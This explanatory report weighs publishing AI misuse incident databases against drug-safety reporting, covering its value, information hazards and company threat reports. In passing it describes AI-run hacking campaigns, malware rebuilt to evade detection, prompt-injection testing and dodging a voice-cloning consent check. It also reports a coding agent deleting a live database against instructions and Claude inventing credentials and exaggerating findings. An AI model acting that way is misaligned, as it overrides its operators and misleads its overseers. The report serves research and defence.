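# Publishing shared databases of AI misuse incidents: benefits, risks and lessons from drug safety

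## What is an AI misuse record, and who collects them?

An AI misuse record describes a case in which someone used artificial intelligence (AI) to do harm, typically a fraud that relied on a cloned voice, an intrusion into a computer network, a fake sexual image of a real person, or a covert political campaign. Volunteers, charities, AI companies, governments and intergovernmental bodies keep databases of these records. Some databases are fully public, while others are never shared outside the organization that holds them.

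How much of this material to publish is an open question. Researchers and journalists want it so they can learn which harms occur and what companies do about them. Drug regulators have long dealt with a similar problem. Since the 1960s they have collected reports of suspected side effects from doctors, patients and manufacturers, and they now publish some of that data. But a misuse record involves a person who meant harm, and other people who mean harm can also read a public database.

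*Misuse* is the use of an AI system by a person or group to cause harm. It doesn't include a robotaxi driving into a flooded road, or an AI agent breaking into a company's servers without being told to. Misuse can occur even when the software works as its makers intended. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives the example of a scam that uses a deepfake (synthetic media that imitates a real person). Like most such databases, the AI Incident Database includes both malfunctions and misuse, so its total size doesn't show how much misuse it records.

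### One fraud, six reports

In an invented case, a fraudster copies half a minute of a man's speech from a video he posted and feeds it to a commercial voice-cloning service. The fraudster then calls the man's mother in her son's voice, describes a car crash and asks for $9,000 in bail money. She sends it. The local newspaper interviews her, and three other outlets pick up the story. She also complains to her bank. Weeks later, staff at the voice-cloning company notice an account that has produced dozens of pleas for bail in different voices and close it.

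What happened to the mother is one *incident*, a single real event, however many people write about it. Each account of it is a *report*, so this incident has six: the four articles, the complaint to the bank, and the company's note of the ban. A *record* is the database entry that an editor builds from the reports they can get. Atherton and McGregor make nearly the same division. They call a source document an "incident report" and the database's short account of the event an "incident ID". They tell editors to add a second article about the same event to the existing entry instead of opening a new one.

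The six reports contain different facts. The articles have the mother's story, the sum she lost and perhaps a guess about the software. The bank has the exact time of the transfer and the account that received it. The company has the audio, the fraudster's payment details and the scripts of the other calls, but it may not know whether anybody paid. No collector would ordinarily see all of this, and somebody would have to work out that the company's ban and the mother's complaint concern the same incident.

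Collectors also disagree about whether an attempt counts. If a bank clerk had stopped the transfer, Atherton and McGregor would still include the case as a "near harm", because someone outside the AI system had prevented the loss. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, reserves "incident" for actual harm and calls a potential harm a "hazard", according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also counts near misses as incidents, and notes that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025.

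Suppose the cloning service had refused to copy the voice. Atherton and McGregor would usually leave that case out, because a built-in safeguard working as designed does not count as a near harm. The rule is sensible for a database of harms, but it excludes evidence of what people tried and failed to do, which companies have and outsiders lack.

### Public databases built from news

The best-known public collection is the AI Incident Database. Its founder writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) that the work began in late 2018, modeled on aviation and nuclear power, where operators keep systematic records of what went wrong. Anyone may submit a case by entering a public source, such as a news article, a court filing or a company's disclosure. An editor then checks whether there was a specific event, whether the source identifies an AI system, whether that system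 helped to produce the harm, whether harm or credible near harm followed, and whether the evidence is adequate. To decide whether the system helped to produce the harm, editors use a "but-for" test, which asks whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI.

If the case passes, the editor writes a cautious title and a description of about 500 characters, then fills in the date, the system involved, its developer, the "deployer" who used it and the people harmed. In a misuse case, the deployer is the wrongdoer. The entry for the invented fraud would include four reports, because the bank's file and the company's note are not public.

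*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database held 5,499 reports and 1,366 incidents in March 2026, or about four reports per incident. The figures came from a tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The database has grown quickly since. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 new records for May to July 2026, the last numbered 1618. By 27 November, record numbers had reached at least 1836, which appears on the database's *Large language model developers* page. That is the highest number visible, not an official total, because editors retire a number when two records turn out to describe the same event.

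In Atherton's batch of 148 records, 64 belong to three groups that mostly involve misuse, with 27 on scams and impersonation, 25 on political and civic influence operations, and 12 on synthetic sexual abuse. This is a rough count of misuse because a few records in the influence group are about chatbots that misjudged a genuine photograph or video, while some misuse is in other groups, such as cybersecurity.

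The OECD's monitor uses no human editor at any step the OECD describes. A commercial service scans more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those that cover the same event. A small language model discards groups that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article individually, and the group gets the majority label. Another model writes the title, summary and type of harm from three leading articles, and compares the new entry with existing ones to check for duplicates.

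In early December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 19,565 entries, more than ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. Most of that gap comes from their different criteria for inclusion. Of the monitor's nine newest entries, all dated 2 December, six were hazards, including a speech by the Greek prime minister to students about deepfakes and a warning from Elon Musk about human extinction. The other three were incidents, two of them copyright disputes. Only the third described misuse that had taken place, in which attackers used an AI-assisted tool to break into servers at an internet provider.

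A third collection, AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), has an even wider scope. For *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) submitted one case to AIAAIC and another to the AI Incident Database to see how intake worked. Both databases accept submissions from anyone, review them before publication, and offer no reward. In May 2024, AIAAIC had 905 incidents and the AI Incident Database had 657. AIAAIC's definition requires that an event "becomes public", which rules out a fraud that only a bank knows about.

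Anyone can submit to the AI Incident Database, but Agarwal and Nene found that four named people had submitted about half of its contents. The most frequent sources were British and American news outlets.

### Company files, referrals and governments

AI companies see misuse that no newspaper covers. They find suspicious accounts through automated filters, outside tips and staff investigators. Staff review what an account did, close it if it broke the rules, and keep a file. A company sometimes describes some of these cases in a *threat report*, a document about misuse that it detected on its own service. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all publish threat reports. The company chooses which cases and details to include, so the number of cases in a report doesn't measure how much misuse its staff found. The voice-cloning company in the invented fraud might describe the bail-scam account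 in a paragraph and never mention the mother, whose name it did not know.

A case can pass from one kind of collection to another. For example, the break-in at the internet provider reached the OECD's monitor through news coverage of an account Microsoft published. Most of what companies know never reaches a collection like the OECD's. McGregor partly blames lawsuits, because a frank written history of harm is what a plaintiff's lawyer would most like to obtain.

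Referral systems pass cases to people who can act on them. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American non-profit, runs the CyberTipline, which receives tens of millions of reports a year about the sexual exploitation of children, whether or not AI was involved. US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know of it, and the public can also file reports. Staff at the centre add what they can, such as a likely location, and pass the report to the police. The centre publishes totals but keeps individual reports confidential.

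For much other misuse, the company decides whether to refer a case. One example in the AI Incident Database is the school shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI's systems had flagged a user's descriptions of gun violence, and the company reviewed the chats and banned the account. It reportedly did not alert the police at the time because it saw no credible and imminent threat, and contacted them after the attack. The database's record of the case now has 45 reports, but the earliest trace of the case in any file on AI use was the company's account ban.

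Governments also receive reports in confidence. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 require companies to notify authorities of certain incidents. McGregor noted in June 2026 that these requirements cover only the most serious or safety-critical incidents, and that the infrastructure to collect, analyse and distribute such data at scale did not yet exist. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026), a set of Carnegie Mellon University slides for a workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, suggests a mandatory federal repository of first-hand reports that officials could investigate, and an anonymous channel for engineers and whistleblowers. Outsiders don't know how many confidential reports exist. A $9,000 loss would be unlikely to meet a threshold for serious incidents. If the mother went to the police, an officer might well record her case as a telephone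 scam without mentioning AI.

### How medicine collects suspicions

Drug regulators rely on *spontaneous reporting*, which means they collect whatever reports doctors, patients and companies choose or are obliged to send in, without following a defined group of people. They use this method, though it seems crude compared with a clinical trial, because trials are too small to reveal rare harms.

Suppose a medicine causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, and 3,000 people take it in trials before approval. The chance that at least one of them has liver failure from it is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^3,000, or about 26%. The manufacturer would need about 30,000 patients for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, and one case would prove little, since people's livers also fail for other reasons. Trials also tend to be short and often leave out pregnant women, the very old and people with several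 illnesses, whereas millions may take the medicine for years after approval.

The drug thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957, and doctors gave it to pregnant women for nausea and sleeplessness. Around 10,000 children were born with severe malformations before it was withdrawn from most markets in 1961 and 1962. Individual doctors raised the alarm after repeatedly seeing an extremely rare defect and asking what the mothers had taken. Britain set up its Yellow Card scheme in 1964 so that such observations would reach one office, and other countries built similar systems.

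A usable report needs only four things: an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected medicine and a harmful event. It doesn't need proof that the medicine caused the event. Regulators collect reports of *adverse events*, which are any harmful events after taking a medicine, including those it didn't cause. For example, a patient's heart attack a week after starting a new tablet belongs in the database even if the two are unrelated. Staff look for combinations of medicine and event that turn up more often than expected, then test the suspected link by other means, such as a study of medical records.

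Because reporting is so open, the reports cannot be used to calculate a rate. A medicine with forty reports of liver failure is not necessarily more dangerous than one with ten. If 4 million people took the first and 100,000 took the second, the second has ten times as many reports per user. A rate requires the number of people at risk or the amount of use, called the *exposure*, which the reports do not provide. Even if regulators knew the exposure, they would not know what share of cases people had reported, and that share changes with publicity, lawsuits and habit. The hospital and the manufacturer may also both report the same case.

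The public AI databases also rely on spontaneous reports. Their editors receive incidents that journalists chose to cover or that volunteers took the time to submit. No one follows a large group of voice-cloning users, or of people who might receive scam calls, to see what happens to them.

The parallel is weaker in two ways. First, a patient or doctor can usually name the medicine, but the mother cannot tell which service made the voice and may not be sure that software made it. Atherton and McGregor accept records in which the exact model is unknown, and forbid editors to infer the developer from a system's style or popularity. Second, patients have little reason to hide a rash, but a fraudster tries to hide the tool, the method and the crime itself.

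### What it means to publish a record

A collector makes at least four decisions about publication, though people debating open databases often treat them as one. The collectors behind existing databases have made these decisions differently.

One decision is which fields to show. An entry for the invented fraud could read: voice clone of an adult child, telephone, one older victim, loss under $10,000. It could also name the cloning service, give the length of the audio sample, reproduce the script and explain how the fraudster got past the service's consent check. The OECD's common framework for reporting AI incidents has 29 criteria, far more than the core fields of the AI Incident Database. Each additional field can help analysts, but it can also embarrass a victim or show others how to copy the misuse. Atherton and McGregor already tell editors to record "elderly scam victims" instead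 of a name when a local story names an elderly scam victim whose identity adds nothing.

Collectors also decide who can read their records. The AI Incident Database offers weekly copies of its data to anyone. When Agarwal and Nene examined AIAAIC, it published most of its data in an open spreadsheet but reserved data on harms for premium members. The operators of an open database have little idea who reads it. In *Funding the AIID*, McGregor (2026) reported nearly 80,000 downloads of the complete database in November 2025 alone, but was unsure how much of the demand came from people and how much from software agents.

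Databases also differ in how quickly they add incidents. The OECD's monitor processes events one to four days after they happen. The AI Incident Database often takes far longer because its editors also work back through old coverage. Its mid-2026 batch, for example, includes a British investment scam dated 2020. Neither delay is a security measure, though a deliberate delay could give a company time to close a loophole before imitators read about it. Timing also matters in McGregor's funding plan, which offers sponsors early and guaranteed access to the data.

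The last choice is what explanation to attach to the records. The AI Incident Database often uses "reportedly" and "allegedly" in its titles, and Atherton and McGregor warn researchers that the records are not a complete count of harm and that counts are not safety rates. The OECD states that it does not independently verify the news it draws on. A person who downloads a spreadsheet of the records may miss warnings that appear only in a separate guide.

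Four considerations affect all of these choices. Open records have *research and accountability value* because outsiders can study patterns of harm and check what companies claim about their own services. They may also give attackers *uplift*, meaning that a particular piece of information makes an attack more likely to succeed or more damaging. Publication can cause *stimulated reporting*, in which publicity, lawsuits or rules change the number or kind of reports while the harm itself stays the same. Finally, the records are open to *misinterpretation*. At least 15 of the 148 records that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo, a country of under two million people. A reader who saw only the counts might conclude that AI deception was unusually common there, but Atherton explains that reports of manipulated media around an election in Kosovo led to a deliberate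 search back through the local press.

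## What do open records let outsiders learn and check?

Open records let people outside AI companies study how harm happens across many cases and compare companies' statements with what took place. Researchers published several studies of both kinds in 2025 and 2026. Most cover misuse and malfunctions together, so readers interested in misuse have to work out which findings apply to it.

### Telling misuse from malfunction

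The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, has used the AI Incident Database to study how AI systems cause harm. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) identified six mechanisms from a close reading of more than 200 incidents, then tested them on a new random sample of 200. Three involve intent: a developer builds a system to do harm ("harm by design"), a user uses a system to cause harm against the developer's wishes ("misuse"), or someone attacks the AI system itself. In the other three, the harm is unintended and comes from errors by the system, failures by the people supervising it, or a system that works as planned in a setting that doesn't suit it. Hoffmann's example of the last is scheduling software that left Starbucks workers with unpredictable hours.

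System errors were the most common mechanism, accounting for 89 of the 200 incidents. In another 48, Hoffmann could not tell harm by design from misuse because the news coverage didn't identify the system. A fake nude image, for instance, might come from a "nudify" app or from a general image generator whose safeguards a user got around. Both are misuse in the ordinary sense, but they need different remedies, since a regulator can ban the app but only the developer can fix the generator's safeguards. For nearly a quarter of the sample, the public record lacked the detail needed to show who should act.

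Hoffmann's cases also show that misuse doesn't require a chatbot or a deepfake. Antisemitic groups once labeled pictures of portable ovens "Jewish baby stroller", a product that doesn't exist. Google's image search then showed the ovens to anyone who searched for the phrase. The search engine worked as its makers intended, by matching words in a query to words beside a picture.

A larger study, *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), collected 1,331 incidents in which someone under 18 was harmed or plausibly could have been. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. Two team members independently assigned almost every incident a type of harm and one main cause, then settled their disagreements.

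Jiao and colleagues attributed 779 incidents to the way people had deployed or governed a system. Snap, for example, put a chatbot in an app with many young users, and the chatbot discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Another 196 were technical failures, such as a school weapons detector that mistook a bag of chips for a gun, after which armed police handcuffed a student. Privacy and data handling accounted for 59. Misuse accounted for 297, or 22%, of which 228 were labeled malicious. The rest were undisclosed or out-of-scope uses, which need not involve intent to harm, so 228 is the better figure for misuse in the strict sense.

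In one of the malicious cases in the collection, students at a school in Almendralejo, Spain, used a commercial app in 2023 to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into nude images, which then spread through group chats. The girls had never used the app, so age checks or parental controls on their own accounts would not have protected them. Jiao and colleagues conclude that the useful controls are those on the image generator. Sexualization was the most common specific harm to individual children in the collection, with 316 incidents. A developer who tests only how a chatbot treats the child using it would miss cases like Almendralejo.

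These figures are uncertain. On a sample of 150 incidents, the two coders' agreement about causes scored 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect. By convention, that is the lowest score that supports even tentative conclusions. One of the distinctions they disagreed on most was between improper and malicious use, and any count of misuse depends on it. The percentages also reflect what the press covers. News outlets report fake nudes at a school but rarely a child gradually becoming dependent on a chatbot. Hoffmann similarly says that recent public debate may have inflated the share of misuse in the AI Incident Database.

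### What safety tests and company filings leave out

Incident records are more useful when researchers compare them with other evidence. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) compares its records with a safety test. The registry covers AI agents, which are systems that use tools to do things such as send email or run code. It holds 487 records of events and vulnerabilities disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026, after the curator merged duplicate accounts of the same event. Each record needs a working source link and a supporting quotation.

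Kumar and colleagues recorded how each case became public and, separately, whether anyone had suffered a real consequence:

| How the case became public | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the field | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker involved | 92 | 87 |
| Flaw or threat reported through responsible disclosure | 199 | 2 |
| Demonstration by researchers | 86 | 3 |

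The field attacks are the closest to misuse, although in some of them the AI system was the target rather than the tool. The registry also leaves out deepfakes, so it misses much of the fraud and sexual abuse found in the general databases. Its main lesson for anyone studying misuse is that many records in such a collection may not be attacks. In this registry, 285 of the 487 records are flaws or demonstrations that almost never hurt anybody.

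The safety test InjecAgent has 1,054 cases, each of which hides an attacker's instruction in material that an agent reads. It doesn't cover the registry's 92 malfunctions, which involved no attacker, so an agent could score perfectly on the test and still fail in these ways. In one of these malfunctions, a coding agent at the software company Replit reportedly deleted a live database after people had repeatedly told it to make no changes.

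There are reasons for some caution here too. A second reviewer checked every record but could see the first reviewer's labels, so this check doesn't measure how often two people working separately would agree. One security researcher's website supplied 75 of the 336 records in the main analysis. Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest they disclose.

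Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, compared AI incidents with what companies tell their investors. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must describe their material risks, those a reasonable investor would think important, and can be held legally liable for misleading statements. The researchers gathered 9,001 incidents from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor, and identified the companies that had provided or deployed the AI system involved in each. For 1,901 incidents, at least one of those companies had filed reports both before and after the incident.

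The researchers then sorted the incidents and the passages about AI in the filings into the same 24 types of risk. Language models did most of the sorting and agreed closely with a human coder on a sample of 100 incidents. For each incident, the researchers checked whether the company had warned of that type of risk before the incident and whether it did so in its next filing.

In 950 cases, half of the total, the company did not warn of the risk before or after the incident. In 845, it had warned of the risk beforehand and kept the warning afterwards. Companies added a warning after the incident in only 99 cases and removed an existing one in seven cases. They disclosed the risk comparatively often for malfunctions, warning before or after 67% of incidents in which a system failed, made errors or came under attack.

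The category that most clearly concerns misuse is fraud, scams and manipulation, because in most of these incidents a user or outsider had used the system for fraud, for example by running deepfake scam advertisements on Facebook. In 42% of the incidents in this category, the company never disclosed this type of risk. Allmendinger and colleagues had expected more disclosure, because fraud ought to worry investors. Their explanation is that the victims bear the loss, partly because US law largely shields platforms from liability for what other people post. For disinformation and surveillance, much of which is also deliberate, companies had disclosed the risk in only two of 64 incidents. Readers of the open databases can therefore learn about a kind of misuse that investors relying on company filings would hardly know had happened.

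Overall, half of the incidents had no matching warning, but that share fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. The matching is generous, since a general sentence about AI and fraud counts as a warning about a specific scam. The sample leaves out companies that were not SEC registrants, including OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any registrant except Alphabet, the owner of Google.

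### From a record to an answer

A journalist or customer can make a smaller, less formal version of the comparison with filings for a single company. A public record gives the date of an event, the system and the harm, and the reader can compare these with what the company said at the time. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Alphabet warned investors about that type of harm both before and after the event. The same month, changes to Google's search cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, but Allmendinger and colleagues found no matching warning in the filing before or the one after. They also found that Meta had added AI agents to its list of possible risks without acknowledging that the risk had already come true.

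The same method works for misuse. For example, a reader can use the record of the Tumbler Ridge school shooting to put OpenAI's account ban, the attack and the company's contact with the police in order. That sequence doesn't prove that the company acted wrongly, just as Allmendinger and colleagues note that a missing warning in a securities filing doesn't prove a breach of the law. But in both cases the reader has a specific question to ask the company.

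Records of similar incidents make it harder to dismiss one as isolated. When a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked police car in California, reporters could write that it was the third such crash into an emergency vehicle, and they criticized Tesla instead of the driver. Repeated misuse is harder to trace to one company because scam victims seldom know which AI product the scammer used, although the platform that carried the scam is often easier to identify.

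Outsiders can also use open records to check who responded to an incident. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) measured how often organizations responded, using a copy of the AI Incident Database downloaded in March 2025, when it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. Since 2023, the database's editors had tried to tag official responses, which they define as a public and direct acknowledgment by an organization allegedly responsible for the system. They had tagged 163 reports across 48 incidents, or 5% of all incidents.

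Richards and colleagues read the 163 tagged reports and found that only five met the definition. Many of the others were companies' remarks to journalists, often blaming a supplier or the user. The official responses that the researchers describe all concerned the company's own product: Microsoft's blog post about its offensive chatbot Tay, a report by the maker of a security robot that had hit a toddler, and Google's statement about Gemini's historical images. In each, the company promised to learn from the event but didn't explain what it had learned or would do differently.

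The count of five probably understates how often companies respond, because the tags cover only what volunteers submitted, and a company may have published a statement that nobody passed on. But Allmendinger and colleagues also found little in companies' SEC filings, which reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%.

In 9.4% of all incidents, nobody knew who had developed or deployed the system, and four-fifths of these involved deepfakes. Richards and colleagues did not expect this group to supply 29% of the incidents with tagged responses. There was no known company to respond, so the responses came from victims, parents, schools, police and politicians.

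The best-documented case began at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, where AI-generated nude images of female students circulated in 2023. Its 21 tagged responses are enough to follow events in order. A parent wrote to other parents, demanding more from the school. The school acknowledged the problem and promised to teach students about it. Police opened an investigation but could not recover any images. A 14-year-old student who said she was among the victims started a charity and went to Washington with her mother to press for legislation. New Jersey committed to drafting a law, and two members of Congress reintroduced a federal bill against sharing such images. Richards and colleagues also noticed that the debate about deepfakes focused on punishing the people who made them and hardly touched on the social media companies whose services let those people stay anonymous.

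The student, the parents and the press caused all of this, not the database. The record let later readers see who had acted and who had not, even though nobody could name the software.

### Cases that companies choose to publish

Companies' threat reports contain details that no news-based database could have collected by itself. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including hacking, influence operations, surveillance and fraud.

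In one case, a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware, and to rebuild the malware until they no longer did. Anthropic identified more than 20 target organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group also broke into companies that run hotel WiFi to reach particular guests' devices. In another case, a French-speaking criminal downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left inside.

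OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) also presents case studies, including romance scams and several covert influence operations, one of them Chinese. OpenAI's summary of the report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), notes that offenders combine AI with ordinary tools such as websites and social media accounts, and that the Chinese operator had used more than one company's model. A single AI company therefore sees only part of some operations. This is a practical reason to share records, since an editor could connect OpenAI's account of a campaign with another company's.

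Google has a wider view of attacks than most because it can learn about them from the victim's side as well as the model's. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) draws on activity involving Gemini, the group's own research and the work of Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, which investigates break-ins for the victims. Google has also announced the first case in which it believes an attacker used AI to develop a zero-day exploit, a way to attack a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Google thinks it may have stopped the attacker from using the exploit on a large scale.

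These threat reports are valuable, but Anthropic says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and are the most notable and novel it found, so readers can't use them to learn what ordinary misuse looks like. Companies also seldom disclose how many cases they chose from.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) provides the closest thing to a systematic sample, covering 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Guru and colleagues matched what each account did to a standard catalog of hacking techniques and found that 69% had used Claude to develop tools such as malware, but only 6.5% had used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network. These findings can help people decide where to put defenses.

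However, the 832 accounts are a subset of those that Anthropic investigated and banned, and Guru and colleagues don't give the full number. They chose accounts whose activity they knew in enough detail to classify, which could easily affect the results. For example, four-fifths of the accounts had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Perhaps most malicious hackers prefer it, or perhaps coding sessions leave fuller traces than chats do, so more of them qualified. Outsiders can't tell which, because they can't compare these accounts with the ones left out.

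### The espionage report of November 2025

A report from November 2025 shows the limits of checking a company's account. In it, Anthropic said that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organizations, and had succeeded against a small number of them. Hackers had used AI for advice and code before, but Anthropic claimed that AI had carried out 80–90% of this operation, with people stepping in only at a few important decisions. Anthropic also acknowledged that Claude had sometimes exaggerated its findings or invented credentials that did not work.

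Guru and colleagues later reported that the group ran Claude Code on a computer set up for security testing and connected it to freely available hacking tools. Claude ran commands itself, decided what to try next and chose which data to collect. The group used 30 techniques from the standard catalog, about as many as each of dozens of accounts that Guru and colleagues considered medium-risk. But they gave the group the maximum risk score of 100 because it had linked the techniques into one largely automatic operation.

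Security researchers criticized the original report for its lack of evidence. It named no victims and included no indicators of compromise, traces such as server addresses and file fingerprints that defenders can search for in their own systems. Companies that investigate intrusions commonly publish these traces. Without them, outsiders could not look for the same attackers or connect the campaign to a known group. Some critics also doubted that a model that invented credentials could have done so much of the work, and pointed out that Anthropic had a commercial interest in making its product seem powerful.

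A company can have good reasons to withhold such details. Victims may not want anyone to know about a break-in, and governments may be investigating. Publishing server addresses would show the attackers which of their machines the defenders have found. The group's instructions to Claude might also help imitators. But the claims are still hard to check without these details, and readers can't tell how much each reason mattered in this case.

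The missing indicators of compromise could have confirmed that the intrusions took place and perhaps who was behind them. They would have revealed little about how much of the work AI did, because a server log looks much the same whether a person or a program typed the command. Only the record of the group's sessions with Claude, which Anthropic holds, could show whether the 80–90% figure is right. The later account by Guru and colleagues can't confirm it, because it relies on Anthropic's own data. An independent investigator would have to see the sessions in confidence to check the figure.

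Later events have weakened one objection, the doubt that AI could run most of an intrusion. By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that every class of attacker it investigated had adopted this way of working, and that free software reproduced much of the setup. Outsiders still can't verify that AI ran most of this particular campaign. Anthropic has also begun to disclose more. For the Russian case, it names the malware, includes indicators of compromise, and points to a July 2026 Microsoft report describing the same hotel WiFi method, which readers can compare with Anthropic's account.

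### Does publication reduce harm?

Plenty of evidence shows that people use open records. It includes the studies already described, the tens of thousands of downloads that McGregor reported, and an experiment cited by Richards and colleagues. In that experiment, teachers used the AI Incident Database in an undergraduate course and found that students came away with a better understanding of AI harms and a greater sense of urgency about them. But none of these researchers measured whether publishing a record made later misuse less common or less damaging.

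People who favor incident reporting often assume that it helps. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that collecting and studying incidents improves accountability and reduces the risk that they will recur. But most of their review describes obstacles. Databases and laws define incidents differently and record different facts, which limits what anyone can learn by comparing them.

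The better evidence comes from neighboring fields. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research that found fewer injuries at US mines after their operators had to include safety records in financial filings. They also cite an audit that publicly compared commercial AI systems' error rates for different groups of people, after which the providers narrowed the gaps. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) want insurers to build a shared database of AI incidents, and point to the Closed Claims Project in medicine. The project pooled malpractice claims and used them to improve medical practice, and they write that this helped bring about a sharp fall in deaths.

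These precedents fit malfunctions better than misuse. In each case, disclosure embarrasses an organization that can remove the hazard, such as a mine operator or a company that can retrain a system that makes too many errors. A fraudster has no reputation to protect, so a public description of the fraud won't make them stop. Publication would have to help other people prevent the harm, such as a platform that removes scam advertisements, a bank that delays a transfer, or a relative who has read about cloned voices and hangs up. The medical example also supports pooling records more than publishing them, since doctors can learn from claims that the public never sees.

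Companies sometimes make changes after an incident. The robotaxi company Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after a crash in October 2023, and Snap added safeguards to its chatbot. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute changes like these to pressure from regulators, courts and the press, not to disclosure in securities filings. Anthropic reports that it strengthened its safeguards after each of the operations described in its September 2026 report, but it could have done that without publishing anything. Any benefit of publication would have to occur elsewhere, for instance at another company that read the report and fixed the same weakness.

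A researcher could look for that by, for example, choosing several methods of fraud, some described in a detailed public record and others known only to the police and the companies. The study would track how often each method succeeded over the next year on services whose staff had no other warning. It would need figures on attempts and losses from banks and platforms, and most of those figures are private.

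## Do published misuse records help attackers?

Most public misuse records probably help attackers very little, because they summarize schemes that criminals already know. A record could help them more if it included a working prompt, a piece of code or an account of how investigators found the culprit. The risk therefore depends on which fields a collector publishes, and it can fall once a company has fixed the weakness the attacker used.

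### Five things an attacker could learn

In the invented bail fraud, someone hoping to copy the crime could learn five different things from a record:

| What the reader learns | Example from the bail fraud | Fields likely to contain it |
|---|---|---|
| The idea | Fraudsters can imitate a relative in trouble | Title, type of harm |
| Proof that it works | A mother paid $9,000 | Harm, loss, outcome |
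| An outline of the method | The fraudster took the voice from a public video and phoned the victim | Description, linked articles |
| Usable material | The call script, or a way past the service's consent check | Attachments, quoted prompts, technical notes |
| How investigators caught the culprit | Staff noticed one account producing many similar pleas | Detection, company response |

The AI Incident Database's own accounts of cases are short, so they mostly give the idea behind a misuse and the proof that it worked. The articles a record cites may also outline the method. Companies describe methods more fully in their threat reports, but often leave out details that imitators could use.

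This danger is called an *information hazard*, which *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen, are a "data hazard". A general idea can be an "idea hazard" if a skilled person could work out the details. Merely showing that something is possible can also make others more likely to manage it. In a misuse record, a tested prompt would be a data hazard, the title would convey the idea, and the sum lost would show that the idea worked.

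Bostrom also describes an "attention hazard", in which someone increases a risk by pointing to information that is already public. An attacker has to search many possible ways to do harm for one that works. A database could shorten the search by putting thousands of cases in one place, where a reader can sort them by type of victim or size of loss. Even a database built only from newspaper articles can therefore help attackers. The help is limited, however, because the largest losses in the news are a poor guide to which frauds usually pay.

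Some people may copy a crime without needing instructions. Bostrom calls the danger of a bad role model a "template hazard". Students might make fake nudes because they read about a case at another school, and removing technical details from the record would then do little to prevent it.

Secrecy has its own risks, because an attacker who notices that somebody is hiding an idea may conclude that it is valuable. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A misuse database with one blacked-out paragraph could attract similar interest. A collector would do better to leave a field out of every public record than to censor it only in the most dangerous ones.

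Bostrom catalogs these hazards but doesn't estimate how common or serious they are. A collector deciding whether to publish a field in a record also has to ask who could use it for defense.

### When publication helps defenders more

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines when publishing research reduces misuse and when it makes misuse worse. It responds to a dispute about GPT-2, a language model whose largest version OpenAI held back in 2019 because people might use it to mass-produce fake text. Critics borrowed an argument from computer security that attackers will find a weakness anyway, so it is better to publish it and let defenders prepare.

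Shevlane and Dafoe agree that publishing a software flaw often helps defenders, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks and many computers then install it automatically. Publishing helps less when the flaw is in a lock. In 2003, a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system with one that had no master key.

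AI misuse is often more like the locks, because the weakness it exploits is hard to fix. Criminals have used synthetic speech to impersonate a company's chief executive over the phone. This worked because people recognize one another by voice, a useful habit that is hard to give up. Software might detect the fake voice, but it could require surveillance of ordinary calls and would sometimes flag real people. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

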